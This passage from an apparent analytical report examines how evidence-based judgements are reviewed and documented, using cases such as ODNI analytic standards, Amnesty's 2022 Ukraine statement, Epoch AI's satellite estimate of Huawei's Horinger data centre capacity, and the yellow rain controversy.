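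American intelligence agencies do much of their formal checking after release. ODNI requires every agency to evaluate its reports against the analytic standards, and also evaluates hundreds of finished reports from the agencies. It uses the results for training and reports its findings to Congress. This may well improve later reports, but it doesn't help officials who have already acted on the ones evaluated.

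An analyst who thinks a report is biased, or that someone has distorted it for political reasons, can go to the analytic ombuds. The ombuds can counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries, but the directive doesn't list a power to stop a report. Analysts outside ODNI must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe these won't keep their complaint confidential. ODNI also surveys analysts about how well the agencies preserve objectivity, which could reveal a problem that nobody wanted to report alone.

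The ombuds has a senior rank and no other job at ODNI, and works independently despite reporting to a deputy director. Confidentiality encourages people to speak, but it also means that the official who reads the report will usually not learn that one of its analysts objected. When agencies disagree, however, ODNI requires analysts to consider significant differences fully and bring them to customers' attention. The 2021 summary on COVID-19, for instance, showed that one agency disagreed with four others, although it did not name the dissenting agency.

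A reviewer with the power to block a finding can also do harm by softening correct judgements. People may ask why a reviewer let through a bold judgement that proved wrong, but they seldom ask about a correct one that the reviewer weakened. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. Reviewers would benefit from the same instruction, since the Canadian forecasts in Mandel and Barnes's study were already too cautious.

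### Amnesty's statement on Ukraine

On 4 August 2022, Amnesty published a long press release accusing Ukrainian forces of fighting in ways that endangered civilians and broke the laws of war. After an outcry, Amnesty promised that outsiders would examine the decisions and working practices behind the statement, according to the Atlantic Council's *Amnesty announces review as Ukraine report backlash continues*.

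Amnesty International's *Ukraine Organizational Report* (2023) describes two inquiries into the press release. The organisation's International Board appointed a team to study how staff had planned, approved and launched it, and what Amnesty should change. The secretary general commissioned five specialists in the laws of war to review the legal analysis. Gillard, Heller and colleagues set out the panel's unanimous position in *Report of the Legal Review Panel on the Amnesty International Press Release*.

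Two Ukrainian accounts, IMI's *Independent reviewers find faults in Amnesty International's report about the UAF* and Espreso's *Independent experts find faults in Amnesty International report accusing Ukraine*, summarise the panel's findings. Both rely on the New York Times, which had seen the panel's report, so they count as one source. The panel agreed that Amnesty was right to examine the conduct of a defender as well as an aggressor, and that Ukrainian forces were often near civilians. But it found that the evidence did not sufficiently support Amnesty's key conclusions that Ukraine had violated international law, and it called the wording "ambiguous, imprecise and in some respects legally questionable".

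The observations largely held up, but the inference drawn from them did not. The laws of war generally require armies to avoid placing military targets in or near densely populated areas as far as feasible. Finding soldiers in a school shows where they were, but to conclude that they broke the law, a researcher also needs some reason to think they could have fought from somewhere else. A reviewer who checked only the photographs and interviews might have approved them all without noticing the problem with the inference.

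The Unit's manual avoids this by keeping the two tasks apart. Investigators may report that they saw soldiers near a building, but it is not their role to say whether an attack was legal. Amnesty exists partly to say when governments break the law, so it could hardly adopt that rule. But it could have had a legal reviewer examine that one step and write down what evidence supported it.

Readers could not easily do the check themselves. In ZMINA's *Regarding Amnesty International's statement on the use of combat tactics*, Ukrainian critics objected that Amnesty never published the full report behind the press release. Articles of War's *The Expert Panel's Review of Amnesty International's Allegations of Ukrainian IHL Violations* (2023) cites a New York Times report that Amnesty also "sat for months" on the critical findings of the panel it had commissioned.

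Amnesty International concluded that it should improve oversight and coordination in a crisis, involve staff across the movement more effectively in decisions, and make sure that people who disagree are heard and that somebody resolves the disagreement fairly. The outside experts agreed to the text of the report containing these recommendations. The recommendations are reasonable, though a little general. It is hard to audit a year later whether all views were heard, but anyone can check whether a file contains a named objection and a reply to it.

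### Does it help to list the alternatives?

One remedy is to make analysts consider other explanations before anyone reviews their work. ODNI requires analysts to assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when a judgement is very uncertain or an unlikely event would have serious effects. They should also identify signs that would make an alternative more or less likely.

The best-known technique for doing so is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it comes out ahead. Here is a small example for Building 5, in which the second row is invented:

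| Evidence | Working servers | Equipment test | Fans run to deceive satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans turning in one image | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Strong heat in every image for two months | Consistent | Inconsistent, unless the test was very long | Inconsistent, unless something else made the heat |

The table shows that the fans fit all three explanations, which an analyst might otherwise overlook. Because the fans alone do little to tell the explanations apart, a reviewer could see from the table why the next purchase should be an infrared image.

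The experimental evidence for ACH is weak. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without ACH. The task had a known probabilistic answer, so the researchers could measure accuracy. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's first idea, was mixed. The researchers also found signs that ACH might make judgements less consistent and less accurate.

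Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami had reported a similar result in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). Analysts who used ACH were better at judging which information was useful, but the control group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. The two papers share two authors and a similar design, so they corroborate each other only to a limited extent.

Simple arithmetic did improve the analysts' estimates in the 2018 study. The analysts often gave probabilities for competing explanations that did not add up to 100%. The researchers adjusted each person's figures so that they did, then combined the figures from several people. Together, these steps reduced the average error by 61% without requiring the analysts to change how they reasoned.

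Considering alternatives may still be useful despite these results. The participants worked alone on an artificial problem with the information supplied, and the researchers measured the accuracy of their probabilities. They did not test whether ACH helps a reviewer follow an argument or notice a missing explanation, and it might. But an organisation that attaches a completed ACH table to a finding should not treat the table as a reason for higher confidence. If it has three analysts available, it would probably gain more by averaging their separate estimates.

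### Do reviewers agree with each other?

A review is of little use if the verdict depends mostly on who does the review. ODNI's rating scale for finished reports is one of the few review methods that outsiders have tested for this problem. For most of the analytic standards, evaluators choose Poor (0), Fair (1), Good (2) or Excellent (3) and explain their choice in comments. Two evaluators agree on a rating, and a third checks its quality.

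The poor agreement between single raters that van Gelder describes became reasonable when his group combined the ratings of three people who had worked independently. A standard formula shows why. If the reliability of one rater is r, on a scale where 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With an invented r of 0.4, three raters reach a combined reliability of 0.67. The second rater adds 0.17 and the third about 0.10, so the benefit of extra raters shrinks quickly. The official procedure may do better or worse than this because its raters discuss their answers. They can correct each other's oversights, but the more senior person can also simply prevail. Van Gelder concludes that outsiders do not know how reliable the method is on real intelligence reports.

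Agreement among three reviewers is also weak evidence that their ratings are sound, since they may all be rewarding the same superficial feature. Raters in the group's study said that the scale encouraged them to tick boxes. For example, to judge whether a report properly separates evidence from assumptions, a rater has to work out what the assumptions are, but a tired rater can just look for the word "assume" and award two points. In a second, more encouraging study by the group, ratings on the scale broadly matched those of team members who judged quality in a different way.

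Total scores would hide the worst failures. Eight of the nine standards have numerical ratings, for a maximum total of 24. A report with hopeless logic but excellent ratings on everything else would score 21, or 88%. Van Gelder doesn't know whether ODNI adds up the scores, but managers like single numbers, and a badly reasoned report could go out with high marks.

He suggests an alternative that suits review before release well. The reviewer starts from full marks and looks for specific faults, rather than confirming that the report has every virtue. An experienced reviewer can do this quickly. It also produces a more useful record, because the analyst can answer a specific fault such as "the 76% comes from the developer" but not a grade such as "Sourcing: Fair".

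### What to keep from a review

A later checker needs to know what the reviewer could have caught. The entries below are for an imaginary review of the Building 5 finding:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's role | Satellite analyst from another team; took no part in the original work; can delay release but not refuse it |
| Material seen | The August image and the draft entry. Did not see the source of the occupancy rate |
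| First answer known? | Not for the smears, which the reviewer examined before reading the draft. Known for everything else |
| Checks repeated | Found the smears and confirmed the image date with the seller. Did not recalculate the site's capacity |
| Disagreement | Reviewer thought "operational" too strong because a test would look the same from above |
| Outcome | Analyst kept the judgement but added the assumption about testing. Reviewer still disagrees. Team leader approved release |

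"Did not see" and "did not recalculate" are probably the most valuable words in the table. Without them, anyone who reads that a satellite analyst reviewed the entry will assume the review covered the capacity figure, when it covered little more than the fans. The next reviewer can also use them to decide where to start.

Reviewers may resist recording a disagreement that they lost, and analysts may resist even more, since an opponent could quote it. But recording the objection and the reply to it shows that the organisation considered the point before an opponent raised it. If the finding later proves wrong, the record also shows whether the reviewer missed the problem or the team leader overruled them, and so whether the organisation needs better reviewers or needs to give them more power.

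## Documenting an estimate of a data centre's computing capacity

In November 2026, Epoch AI put the working capacity of Huawei's Horinger site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, supported by 170 megawatts of IT power. Epoch uses "IT power" to mean the most electrical power the computing equipment could draw at once, excluding cooling and other building loads. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI's overview of its database. A government with Horinger's electricity bills might therefore see a much lower number even if the estimate were right.

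Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain the main steps behind the two figures, and Epoch's database entry gives running totals as each building opens. Using both, a reader can redo most of the arithmetic.

### From cooling towers to megawatts

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the equipment that removes the heat shows roughly how much power a building can use. Epoch's analysts identify the type of cooling equipment in a satellite image, count the units and measure their fans. They then apply a statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that predicts how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI converts the result into IT power as follows:

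IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

The overhead is there because the cooling equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch's analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their cooling model gave a total capacity of 210.5 MW. According to a permit for the site, the towers could handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which comes to 211.7 MW by a standard industry conversion. The two figures differ by less than 1%. This is a good test of the cooling model, but it doesn't test the next step, which is estimating computing capacity from cooling capacity.

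The Horinger campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the North zone because its buildings have far fewer cooling towers, and modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry average power for the same space. That left four apparently complete buildings, with a combined IT power capacity of 286 MW.

The database entry, however, gives only 216 MW for the same four buildings once the last of them opens. The rack occupancy rate explains the difference, since 76% of 286 MW is about 217 MW. So the 170 MW given for the three buildings now operating is about 76% of the roughly 224 MW their cooling could support. Epoch mentions the occupancy rate only in the entry's note on Building 6, still under construction, so a reader looking for today's figure could easily miss it.

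This assumption has a large effect. The site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents if the three buildings were full, and about 53,000 if they were half full. Huawei's flagship could well be fuller than the district average, but Building 5 had only just opened in August, and a new building often takes months to fill.

In the running totals, Buildings 1, 2 and 4 account for 42, 46 and 45 MW, but Building 5 accounts for 83 MW. If the buildings are nearly identical, a checker would want to see the cooling units for Buildings 4 and 5 counted side by side. The difference may have a simple explanation, such as a denser set of towers on Building 5, but it is worth checking because that building provides almost half of the site's estimated capacity and the evidence that it is running is the smears on its fans.

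### From megawatts to chips

A satellite can't see which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time, assuming that four months pass between sale and deployment. On that basis, Building 1 has a mixture of two Huawei chips, the Ascend 910C and the older 910B, and the other buildings have only the 910C. Epoch's general formula for the number of chips is:

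Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power draw of the AI chip alone. Server overhead adds the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside the server, and IT overhead adds the rest of the computing equipment. For servers not made by Nvidia, Epoch combines the two overheads into a factor of 1.74, taken from the specifications of an Nvidia server. The method therefore assumes that Huawei's servers divide their power roughly as Nvidia's do.

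The result for Horinger is about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts for each chip with its share of the overheads. The last step turns chips into a common unit:

H100-equivalents = chip quantity × 8-bit operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is half the figure on Nvidia's data sheet for the H100. Nvidia's figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the calculations, and Epoch believes that most large training runs don't use it. Using the full figure would halve the estimated performance of every other chip relative to the H100.

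According to Huawei's disclosures, a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, so 105,000 of them come to about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The 910Bs account for the rest of the total. Huawei has a commercial interest in the 0.76 figure, but it is based on a specified peak that other owners of the chip can test.

The whole chain looks like this:

| Step | Value | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Some cooling tower fans have coloured smears | Buildings 1, 4 and 5 | Observation |
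| Cooling units and fans are visible on the buildings | Counted and measured by analysts | Observation |
| The buildings are operating | Three buildings | Judgement |
| The cooling could support this much IT power | About 224 MW | Judgement, using the cooling model |
| Racks are as full as the district average | 76% | Assumption |
| IT power | 170 MW | Judgement |
| Chips go into service four months after sale | Mostly 910C | Assumption |
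| Each chip needs this much power, with overheads | About 1.5 kW | Assumption |
| Number of chips | About 113,000 | Judgement |
| A 910C equals this many H100s | 0.76 | Assumption, based on Huawei's disclosures |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Judgement |

Anyone with the images can check the first two rows. Cottier and Bye offer some support for the chip numbers by comparing them with national sales. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips, so Horinger would have used about a ninth of them. This shows that Huawei had enough chips to fill the buildings, but it doesn't show that Huawei installed them there.

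A wrong guess about the chips could skew the estimate more than a miscounted tower. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press report on Epoch's findings, cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. If Horinger secretly contained those Nvidia chips, its 170 MW would mean roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. This is implausible for Huawei's own showpiece, but less so for a data centre whose owner buys from several suppliers.

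### The same chip at another site

Another way to check a calculation is to see whether its author did it the same way elsewhere. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), an entry for a different data centre in Inner Mongolia, estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents from 221 MW of IT power, also with 910C chips. If each chip is worth 0.76 of an H100, the VNET figures imply about 1.37 kilowatts per chip. The figures for the three Horinger buildings with only 910Cs imply about 1.56 kilowatts, 14% more.

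VNET may use different servers. The two calculations may instead treat IT overhead differently, since the ratio between them matches Epoch's standard overhead of 1.14. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the published figures are rounded and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.11 to 1.17. An auditor could ask Epoch whether the calculations treat the overhead differently. The answer would matter a little, because using VNET's ratio for Buildings 4 and 5 would raise the Horinger total from 81,000 to about 90,000.

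### A building without chips

Building 6 had no working servers in August 2026, so Epoch forecast its capacity from reports about the plans. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 AI accelerator cards and will use Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Epoch assumed the 950DT version because of the timing and applied the 76% occupancy rate again, which gives 76,000 chips.

The speed of a 950DT can be worked out from Huawei's announcement of a much larger system. According to Notebookcheck's *Huawei Atlas 950 SuperCluster unveiled with 524 ExaFLOPS AI performance*, that system performs 524 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations a second with "over 500,000" chips. Each chip therefore performs about 10¹⁵, or half as many as an H100, and Building 6 would add:

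76,000 × 10¹⁵ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 38,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch's running total rises from 104,000 to 141,000, an increase of 37,000, while the calculation above gives 38,400 before rounding. Rounding probably accounts for most of the gap, because each total is rounded to the nearest thousand and the real increase could be anything from 36,000 to 38,000. The occupancy rate also seems to be slightly under 76%, judging by the ratio of 216 MW to 286 MW. The entry links to Epoch's calculations, where a checker could confirm whether Epoch also used a slightly lower speed for the chip. A difference of 1,000 is tiny compared with the other uncertainties.

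If Huawei filled the building with 76,000 of the older 910C chips instead of the 950DT, it would add about 58,000 H100-equivalents. The newer 950DT counts for less in this unit, which measures only peak 8-bit arithmetic. ChinaTalk points out that memory and software also affect how useful a chip is. Huawei may well prefer the 950DT for reasons that the unit leaves out.

The opening date is also an estimate. Epoch averaged two precedents. Earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and a similar Huawei building at Wuhu took an estimated 550 days. The resulting date, 17 February 2028, is more precise than an average of this kind can support, and "early 2028" would convey about as much as Epoch knows.

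### How far off the estimate could be

In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its cooling model was almost exactly right. In other cases, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. Epoch AI also reports that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For Horinger, that means about 121 to 238 MW.

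These results probably overstate the model's accuracy. The largest error was bigger before Epoch tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. A model will usually do better on the data it was tuned on than on a new site. A fairer test would leave some data centres out of the tuning and check how well the model predicts their cooling capacity. The product specifications also suggest that real cooling capacity can range from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, though Epoch hasn't seen errors that large.

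The stated error has fallen from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, a Polish article from January 2026, reported Epoch's 80% range as 66–150% of the estimate, which gives the earlier factor. The improvement may be real, but a reader would need to know whether the new figure comes from new sites or from a closer fit to old ones. Most of the data centres in the database are American. If most of the reference sites are too, the model might be less accurate in Inner Mongolia, where builders could choose different equipment or install more spare cooling.

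The factor of 1.4 applies only to power. For computing capacity, Cottier and Bye give a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which has to cover the chips as well. (The upper end happens to equal Epoch's forecast for 2028, and the two are easy to confuse.)

A rough calculation shows how much uncertainty the later steps add. If the errors in power follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate that is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time is within a factor of about 1.54 in 90% of cases. Applying that factor to 81,000 gives a range of about 53,000 to 125,000. The published interval is wider, and on the same assumptions roughly 60% of its variance comes from something other than the power model. Finding out what is in the racks would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than a better cooling model would.

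Whether the range is narrow enough depends on the claim. Cottier and Bye write that Horinger has less than one-tenth the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The central estimates of 81,000 for Horinger and about 1.1 million for Colossus 2 support this. But the top of Horinger's range, 141,000, would be nearly 13% of Colossus 2, so "less than one-tenth" is likely rather than certain. Every value in the range supports the looser claim that Horinger is "far behind" Colossus 2.

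An interval also can't show how sure Epoch is that the buildings are operating. Cottier and Bye write that three of the buildings are "already up and running", but give no likelihood. If Building 5 were empty, the central estimate would fall to 41,000, which is still inside the interval but near the bottom. Epoch could state a probability that each building is operating, and a range for its capacity if it is. An analyst with new evidence about the fans could then change the probability without changing the range.

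### Six estimates in Abilene

Sometimes there is evidence besides the cooling model. For Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's data centre in Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on total facility power, which includes cooling and other loads as well as IT power. Their values ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. Some were direct reports of power capacity, and others came from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. After comparing them, Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the "most trustworthy and consistent" figure.

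The chosen figure is near the bottom of the range, whose midpoint is about 165 MW. It may be correct, because Epoch considers a calculation from known chips more reliable than one from cooling equipment, and so would be right to give such a calculation more weight than it would get in a simple average. But another analyst could choose 147 or 165 MW from the same six numbers, and the published explanation doesn't give the weight assigned to each source.

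The six estimates may also share errors. Crusoe, the company developing the site, published a report with both the power capacity and the number of chips. If Epoch took one estimate directly from that power figure and calculated another from the chip count, both would depend on one company's account of its own project. Their agreement would mainly show that Crusoe's figures were consistent with each other. Counting fans from above is more independent because it relies on equipment visible at the site rather than on Crusoe's statements.

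Company statements can be misread. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 chips. In Epoch's experience, an industry source that reports "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 B200s, but taken literally, the phrase means 100,000.

Xataka reports that Epoch made similar cross-checks for Horinger, comparing its cooling estimate of 286 MW with the capacity of the electrical substation (304 MW) and of the backup generators (230 MW). These figures are fairly close to the estimate, but they are directly comparable only if all three measure the same kind of power. If the 304 MW also has to supply the cooling, Epoch's usual ratios of 1.2 to 1.4 between total power and IT power would leave only about 217 to 253 MW for the computers. Xataka doesn't say whether Epoch had already adjusted for this.

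The generators are weaker evidence of the maximum, because operators often buy enough to run the whole site but sometimes buy far fewer. Epoch finds the smaller purchases increasingly common at the largest data centres. The substation and generators show what the designers planned for, and they would look the same whether the racks were full or empty, so neither can be used to correct the 76%.

### The wrong kind of fan

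At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, the cooling model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which Epoch's analysts considered unrealistic for a building of that size. They had used the formula for evaporative cooling towers and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which can look similar from above but remove much less heat for their size.

The factor of 1.4 describes how far the model tends to be wrong when the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. It does not account for misidentified equipment, so a range calculated around 1.5 gigawatts would have been as misplaced as the central figure. The analysts caught the mistake with a crude check against the size of the building, but a smaller error from the same cause could have looked plausible and gone unnoticed.

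At Horinger, some direct evidence suggests that the equipment was identified correctly. In March 2026, Epoch's analysts saw what appeared to be condensed water vapour above at least one tower on Building 1. They took this as a sign that the building was running, but it also suggests that the tower is evaporative, since a dry condenser would not be expected to produce vapour. The observation is worth recording under both operating status and cooling type, because a reader who accepts that Building 1 is running may still doubt how it is cooled.

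The method does not work at all for some other buildings. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can contain tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch excludes these from the cooling model. It also expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. That seems likely, though an owner who wanted to hide a data centre might accept some inefficiency to keep the design.

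### Counting chips that nobody can see

An analyst estimating the number of smuggled chips doesn't even have a building to start from. ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing capacity available to China included these chips, along with legal imports, chips made in China and foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. The total was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk named the secrecy of smuggling as one of the two main reasons the figure was so uncertain, and said it was confident only that the figure was right to within an order of magnitude.

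A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the same quantity from demand. He calculated that running China's AI services would take the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working continuously. Deployed chips are busy only part of the time, so he divided by 55% to get about 431,000. Adding a training cluster of 128,000 brought the total to about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of the country's chips are in operation at a given moment, because others are in reserve, in transit or not yet online. Dividing by 20% gave 2.8 million, almost the same as his colleague's figure.

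The two analysts followed good practice by not sharing their numbers until both had finished, but their agreement is still weaker evidence than it looks. The second analyst considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last step, which would have put his answer anywhere from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Two methods this imprecise will sometimes agree closely by luck, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

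Readers can check the Horinger figure by buying an image and counting the towers, but if they doubt an estimate of the number of smuggled chips, they can mostly just argue about which reports of smuggling to believe and how many cases nobody discovered. The record for a smuggling estimate should therefore give a wide range and explain in more detail how the analyst chose it.

Smuggled chips have to run somewhere, so some may already be in buildings that Epoch has measured. An analyst who added a smuggling estimate to a total based on satellite images would count those chips twice.

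### Grading Epoch's record

Epoch's record is unusually open for work written for the public. Its gaps matter more to a reader who wants to dispute the result.

| Practice | What Epoch publishes | What a checker would still want |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Dated observations for each building, links to its calculations | Who reported the 76%, and what they counted as an occupied rack |
| Assumptions | Formulas and default values | The assumption about why fans turn; the occupancy rate beside the current total |
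| Dependence | A warning that some of its datasets draw on each other | Which of the six Abilene estimates share an origin |
| Confidence | A 90% interval for Horinger's capacity | The interval next to the 81,000 in the database; a likelihood that each building is operating |
| Review | "Every data point is vetted by our team" | Who did it, what they repeated and where they disagreed |
| Corrections | The Fairwater error and its cause | Old values beside new ones, with the reason for each change |

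The sources are the strongest part of the documentation. Epoch AI's *satellite explorer* marks the buildings, substation, backup power and cooling equipment, so a reader can see what the analysts thought each object was. Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) lets anyone download the data as a spreadsheet and reuse it with credit, and gives an address for questions. A checker will usually have to buy the original high-resolution images, but can find out which dates to ask for.

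Epoch is also more careful than most organisations about whether its sources are independent. It estimates which chips are in a data centre partly from a second dataset on who owns which chips, but some of that dataset comes from its own analysis of data centres. Its ownership figures for Elon Musk's xAI, for example, are based on xAI's buildings. Using those figures to estimate which chips are in the same buildings would be circular. Epoch therefore relies only on the independent parts of the ownership data, and explains the problem in a footnote.

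Epoch AI could easily improve how it records confidence by following its older database of computing clusters, which has columns for how certain an entry is, the reason for that rating and whether the entry might duplicate another. The text of the Horinger entry has no equivalent, and the interval appears only in a separate article.

Review is the weakest part of the documentation. "Vetted" could mean that a second analyst counted the cooling units without seeing the first count, or that someone glanced at the total. For Horinger, Epoch could record in one line per building which kind of review took place. This would be particularly useful for Building 5, whose power estimate is much higher than the others'.

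Outsiders can find some of Epoch AI's errors by checking its dated forecasts. When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it expected Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio to pass 1 gigawatt of total power in May 2026. A year later, Prometheus was not among the five largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking by IT power, and the fifth had only 473 MW. Total power is usually 20–50% higher than IT power, so Prometheus probably had no more than about 710 MW of total power, unless Epoch AI had changed which buildings it counted as part of the site. Colossus 2 was also behind, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents against the 1.4 million Epoch AI had forecast for 2026.

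Those forecasts are about construction, which often runs late, so they don't show that the cooling model is wrong. But they are a reason to treat the February 2028 date for Building 6 with some suspicion. If Epoch published its past forecasts alongside their outcomes, readers could work out how much delay to expect.

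## How states have contested each other's technical evidence

In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons for use in Laos and Cambodia, and of testing nuclear weapons above an agreed limit. In 2011, international inspectors published evidence that Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon, and Iran said the underlying documents were forged. The accused governments and outside scientists could check very different things in each dispute, so better evidence had more chance of changing minds in some disputes than in others.

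### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981, US secretary of state Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that his government had physical evidence of toxin warfare. He said that samples from Southeast Asia contained high levels of three mycotoxins (poisons made by moulds) that did not occur naturally in the region. The alleged victims included Khmer Rouge soldiers in Cambodia and the Hmong, a highland people in Laos, many of whom had fought for the CIA. Refugees described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain.

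According to *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987), the physical evidence at the time of the speech was one leaf and stem sample from Cambodia. A Thai army officer had given it to an American embassy official. It reportedly came from an area where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill, but they had seen no spraying or chemical shells. An embassy doctor who examined patients attributed their symptoms to malaria, other natural diseases and possibly battle fatigue. Somebody had noted mould on the portion sent to a University of Minnesota laboratory. Since moulds make these toxins, that alone was a good reason for a second test. Army intelligence staff thought it "ill-advised" to publish without one, but the State Department went ahead.

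Robinson and his co-authors were prominent critics of the accusation, though they relied heavily on the government's declassified telegrams. Two of them, Meselson and Robinson, gave a fuller account two decades later in *The Yellow Rain Affair* (2008). Tucker's *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (2001) gives more space to the government's defenders.

Three laboratories tested portions of the same yellow powder from Laos, labelled C-168-81. Minnesota reported 143 parts per million of a toxin called T-2, the most it found in any sample. The US Army's chemical laboratory and Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down found no T-2, though both should have been able to detect a few parts per million. The army laboratory eventually tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks without finding the toxins in any of them.

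Defenders of the accusation replied that the toxins had decomposed before the government laboratories tested the samples. Tucker cites a US Navy researcher who found that such toxins disappear from leaf surfaces in less than a week. Meselson and Robinson answer that pure T-2 is stable, and that no experiment seems to show it breaking down in samples stored as these were. Rapid decay would also make the Minnesota result harder to explain. That laboratory received C-168-81 seven months after the supposed attack, so the toxin would have had to last until then and have decomposed over roughly the next year.

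Contamination is a more likely explanation. The Minnesota laboratory had published more than 20 papers on these toxins in the previous four years, and a trace left on glassware can produce a false positive. Laboratories guard against this by testing control samples, in this case from people with no known exposure. The US government said the toxins had appeared only in samples from alleged attacks, but a 1987 army intelligence report listed positive results for 24 of 146 controls, or about 16%. The Minnesota laboratory had earlier found the toxins in nearly 40% of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. If the two rates are comparable, a positive result was only about 2.4 times as likely for an alleged victim as for a control. Such a result would raise a 50% probability of an attack to about 71%, and a difference in diet could account for the gap between the two rates. Meselson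 and Robinson caution that confirming the count of controls would require an audit of the original records.

### Pollen, bees and witnesses

American investigators had held samples of the yellow material since 1979 without identifying its main ingredient. In January 1982, a scientist at Porton Down put some under a microscope and saw pollen. Laboratories in several countries later examined at least 100 samples, all of which consisted mainly of pollen.

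American officials explained the pollen by suggesting that the Soviets had added it to carry the toxins into people's lungs. One army analyst called it a "very clever mixture". This theory could be tested, because pollen from a factory should be well mixed. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that no two spots contained the same combination of pollen types, even on a single leaf. The pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. Many of the grains were also empty shells, like those that honeybees leave after digesting the contents. When Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale, heard a description of the spots, he concluded that they were bee faeces.

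In March 1984, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched wild bees, flying too high to be easily seen, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. A US government team went to check and was caught in a similar shower the next month. In 1976, villagers in China's Jiangsu province had feared that yellow showers were poison sprayed from aircraft. Chinese scientists found pollen and attributed the showers to bees. They published this in 1977, four years before Haig's speech, so they could not have been taking sides in the dispute.

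Much of the remaining evidence came from interviews. In 1979, army interviewers used a questionnaire whose first questions were about people's health before "this incident" and where they were when it happened. Their interpreters selected only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks. From late 1983, a joint team from the State and Defense Departments questioned some of the earlier witnesses again. One man who had said he saw an attack "with his own eyes" now said he had heard about it from others.

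The team also interviewed three families who had lived ten metres apart and could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. This weakened the claim in Haig's report to Congress that intelligence showed military activity at the time and place of every reported lethal attack, another part of the case. In a war zone, an analyst can probably find military activity near almost any village if the date is uncertain by several months.

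Laos and Vietnam refused to let a group of UN experts visit the alleged attack sites. The group concluded in 1982 that the allegations were unproven but that it could not disregard the circumstantial evidence. The United States would not release the secret intelligence that it said supported the charge. Useful checking was therefore mostly limited to samples and interviews. American government investigators did much of it themselves, through the army laboratory and the joint team, though allied laboratories and university scientists also examined samples.

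The governments that checked the evidence were slow to publish their findings. Britain said in June 1982 that it believed chemical weapons had been used. It did not reveal until May 1986 that Porton Down had found no toxins in any of its samples. In the meantime, some Americans claimed that Britain was hiding evidence of an attack. Ashton, Meselson and colleagues publicly urged governments to release their studies. The joint American team's negative conclusions became known only through freedom of information requests.

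The critics also had to abandon Meselson's suggestion that toxins in mouldy food had made the villagers ill. In a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece, *The 'Bee Feces' Theory Undone*, Kucewicz (1985) reported that Meselson's own samples of food and faeces from Thailand had tested negative for these toxins. British scientists later found such toxins in Thai crops, but neither result affects the evidence that the yellow spots came from bees.

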